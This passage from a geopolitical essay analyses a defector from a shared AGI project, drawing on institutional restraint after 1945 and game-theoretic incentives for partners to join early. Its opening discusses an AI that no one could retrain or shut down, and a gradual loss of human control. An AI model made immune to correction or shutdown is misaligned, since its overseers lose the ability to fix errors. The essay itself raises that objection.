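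This guarantee could in principle survive the defector's victory, since it would not depend on how strong the partners still were. But it would hold only if the defector could not retrain the AI, turn it off, build a stronger one, change the law or send its army to destroy the data centres. The defector would in effect have handed military and political power to a machine. Forethought concedes that this might seem insane to the United States. It also compares verifying the guarantee to predicting who would win a civil war, which is much harder than checking a technical property of the model.

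The safeguard also conflicts with protection against a loss of control. An AI that nobody can shut down would reliably protect the defector's allies only if its training succeeded. If the training went slightly wrong, the feature that stopped the defector from betraying its allies would also stop everyone from correcting the mistake. Partners that think a loss of control is likely should therefore be reluctant to ask for the full guarantee.

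Forethought expects a more gradual process, in which such systems take over more and more functions and there is no clear moment when people can no longer regain control. In the meantime, it recommends smaller demands, such as the right to see the rules that govern powerful AI in the US government and a requirement that military AI obey international law. The partners could ask the defector for the same things. They might be able to use chips and kill switches to hold it to its promises for a while, and use that time to press for longer-lasting protections. They would have to start pressing while they still had leverage.

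### Could institutions restrain a growing power?

Dominant states have sometimes deliberately limited their own power. In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry studied how the winners of great wars built new orders, notably in 1815, 1919 and 1945. He argues that a victor may do better to bind itself through institutions than to dominate weaker states or walk away from them. It accepts rules and gives other states a voice in return for their willing cooperation.

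The United States after 1945 is his best example. It was far stronger than its allies, yet it worked through bodies such as NATO and the International Monetary Fund, where the allies could object and bargain. He thinks democracy made this restraint more believable, because foreign governments could watch American debates, lobby officials and see policy changes coming.

The leader gains from binding rules because its advantage will probably shrink. While it is strongest, it can write rules that suit it, and those rules may still serve it after others catch up. A defector with a growing lead would do better to wait. In the earlier worked example, its share of all capability rose from 33% to 67% in two years. If it accepted binding rules at the start, the terms would reflect a third of the world's power when it expected to hold two thirds before long. Its partners could therefore expect it to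 abandon any rules it had accepted too soon.

Institutions also restrain a leader partly because it would lose something by leaving. After 1945, for example, the United States needed bases, markets and allies against the Soviet Union. A leader can still break its word when it thinks it can bear the consequences. In August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, ending a central promise of the postwar monetary system without consulting the governments that had relied on it. The alliance survived, so one broken promise need not destroy a wider order, but the allies had no means of making the United States resume the exchange.

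NATO is now under strain too. *In Ankara, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling From NATO* (Fix and Terkhorn, 2026) describes the alliance's July summit as the possible start of a transition that could leave Europe less secure. The treaty is still in force, so the strain shows how much an institution's value can depend on its strongest member's policy.

The AGI project was itself an institution meant to restrain its members, so a defector that had just broken its rules would also find it hard to convince anyone that it would follow new ones. Much of the defector's AI programme would be secret, so even a democratic defector could not offer the openness that Ikenberry's argument relies on.

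Self-restraint might still appeal to a defector that was unsure of winning. If its leaders thought the lead could stall, or feared a superpower outside the project, they would have reason to make friends while they could. They might also fear their own successors. A prime minister worried that an extremist would inherit the world's most powerful AI could want foreign inspectors and shared control. The partners would get the best terms from such a government before it became confident of winning, and should ask for arrangements that are physically difficult to undo, such as data centres in the partners' own countries.

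### Why partners might hurry to join

When all five partners are willing to resist and three are enough to resist successfully, the defector needs to win over only three of them, as in the threshold game. The other two would get worse terms, so each partner has a reason to settle early.

Suppose that an early joiner gets 6 if the defector wins and that a late one gets 3. If the partners all hold firm, the defector fails and each gets 7, while a partner that deserted them gets only 4. Let *r* be the probability that the others are about to desert. A partner that can join before them compares

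hold firm: 7 − 4*r*

join first: 4 + 2*r*.

A member that can move first should join if *r* is above 50%. If it has no head start and all five members apply together for the three early places, its expected payoff from a rush falls from 6 to 4.8, and it should join only if *r* is above 62.5%. So the chance to move first makes the coalition more fragile, even though all five would be better off if none joined the defector.

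The defector can encourage the rush in two ways. If it raises the early terms from 6 to 8, a partner with a head start should join when *r* is above 37.5%. Cutting the late terms from 3 to 1 has the same effect, and the defector gives up nothing by doing so. It could therefore announce a deadline after which the terms get worse. A deadline also makes each partner wonder what the other four are doing, which may itself raise *r*.

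The UAE's experience modestly supports the idea that states benefit from committing early. It aligned itself with the United States well before the June 2026 cut-off, and by July it had secured chips on terms that many states would want. But it also had money, energy and military help to offer, so a state that committed equally early with less to offer might have got much less.

Doubts about whether the defector will keep its promises limit the rush to join early. An early joiner gives up its leverage first and has to trust the defector for longest. If it gets 6 when the defector keeps its word and 1 when it doesn't, joining early is worth 1 + 5*h* on average, where *h* is the chance that the defector keeps its word. That is better than the 3 for late joiners only if *h* is above 40%. Members might put the chance lower than that for a defector known mainly for breaking an agreement.

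The defector could make its promises more credible by giving early joiners things it can't easily take back. Partners should therefore watch what the first state to join actually receives. The others have more reason to hurry to join if that state receives a great deal, and more reason to wait for each other if it receives only promises.
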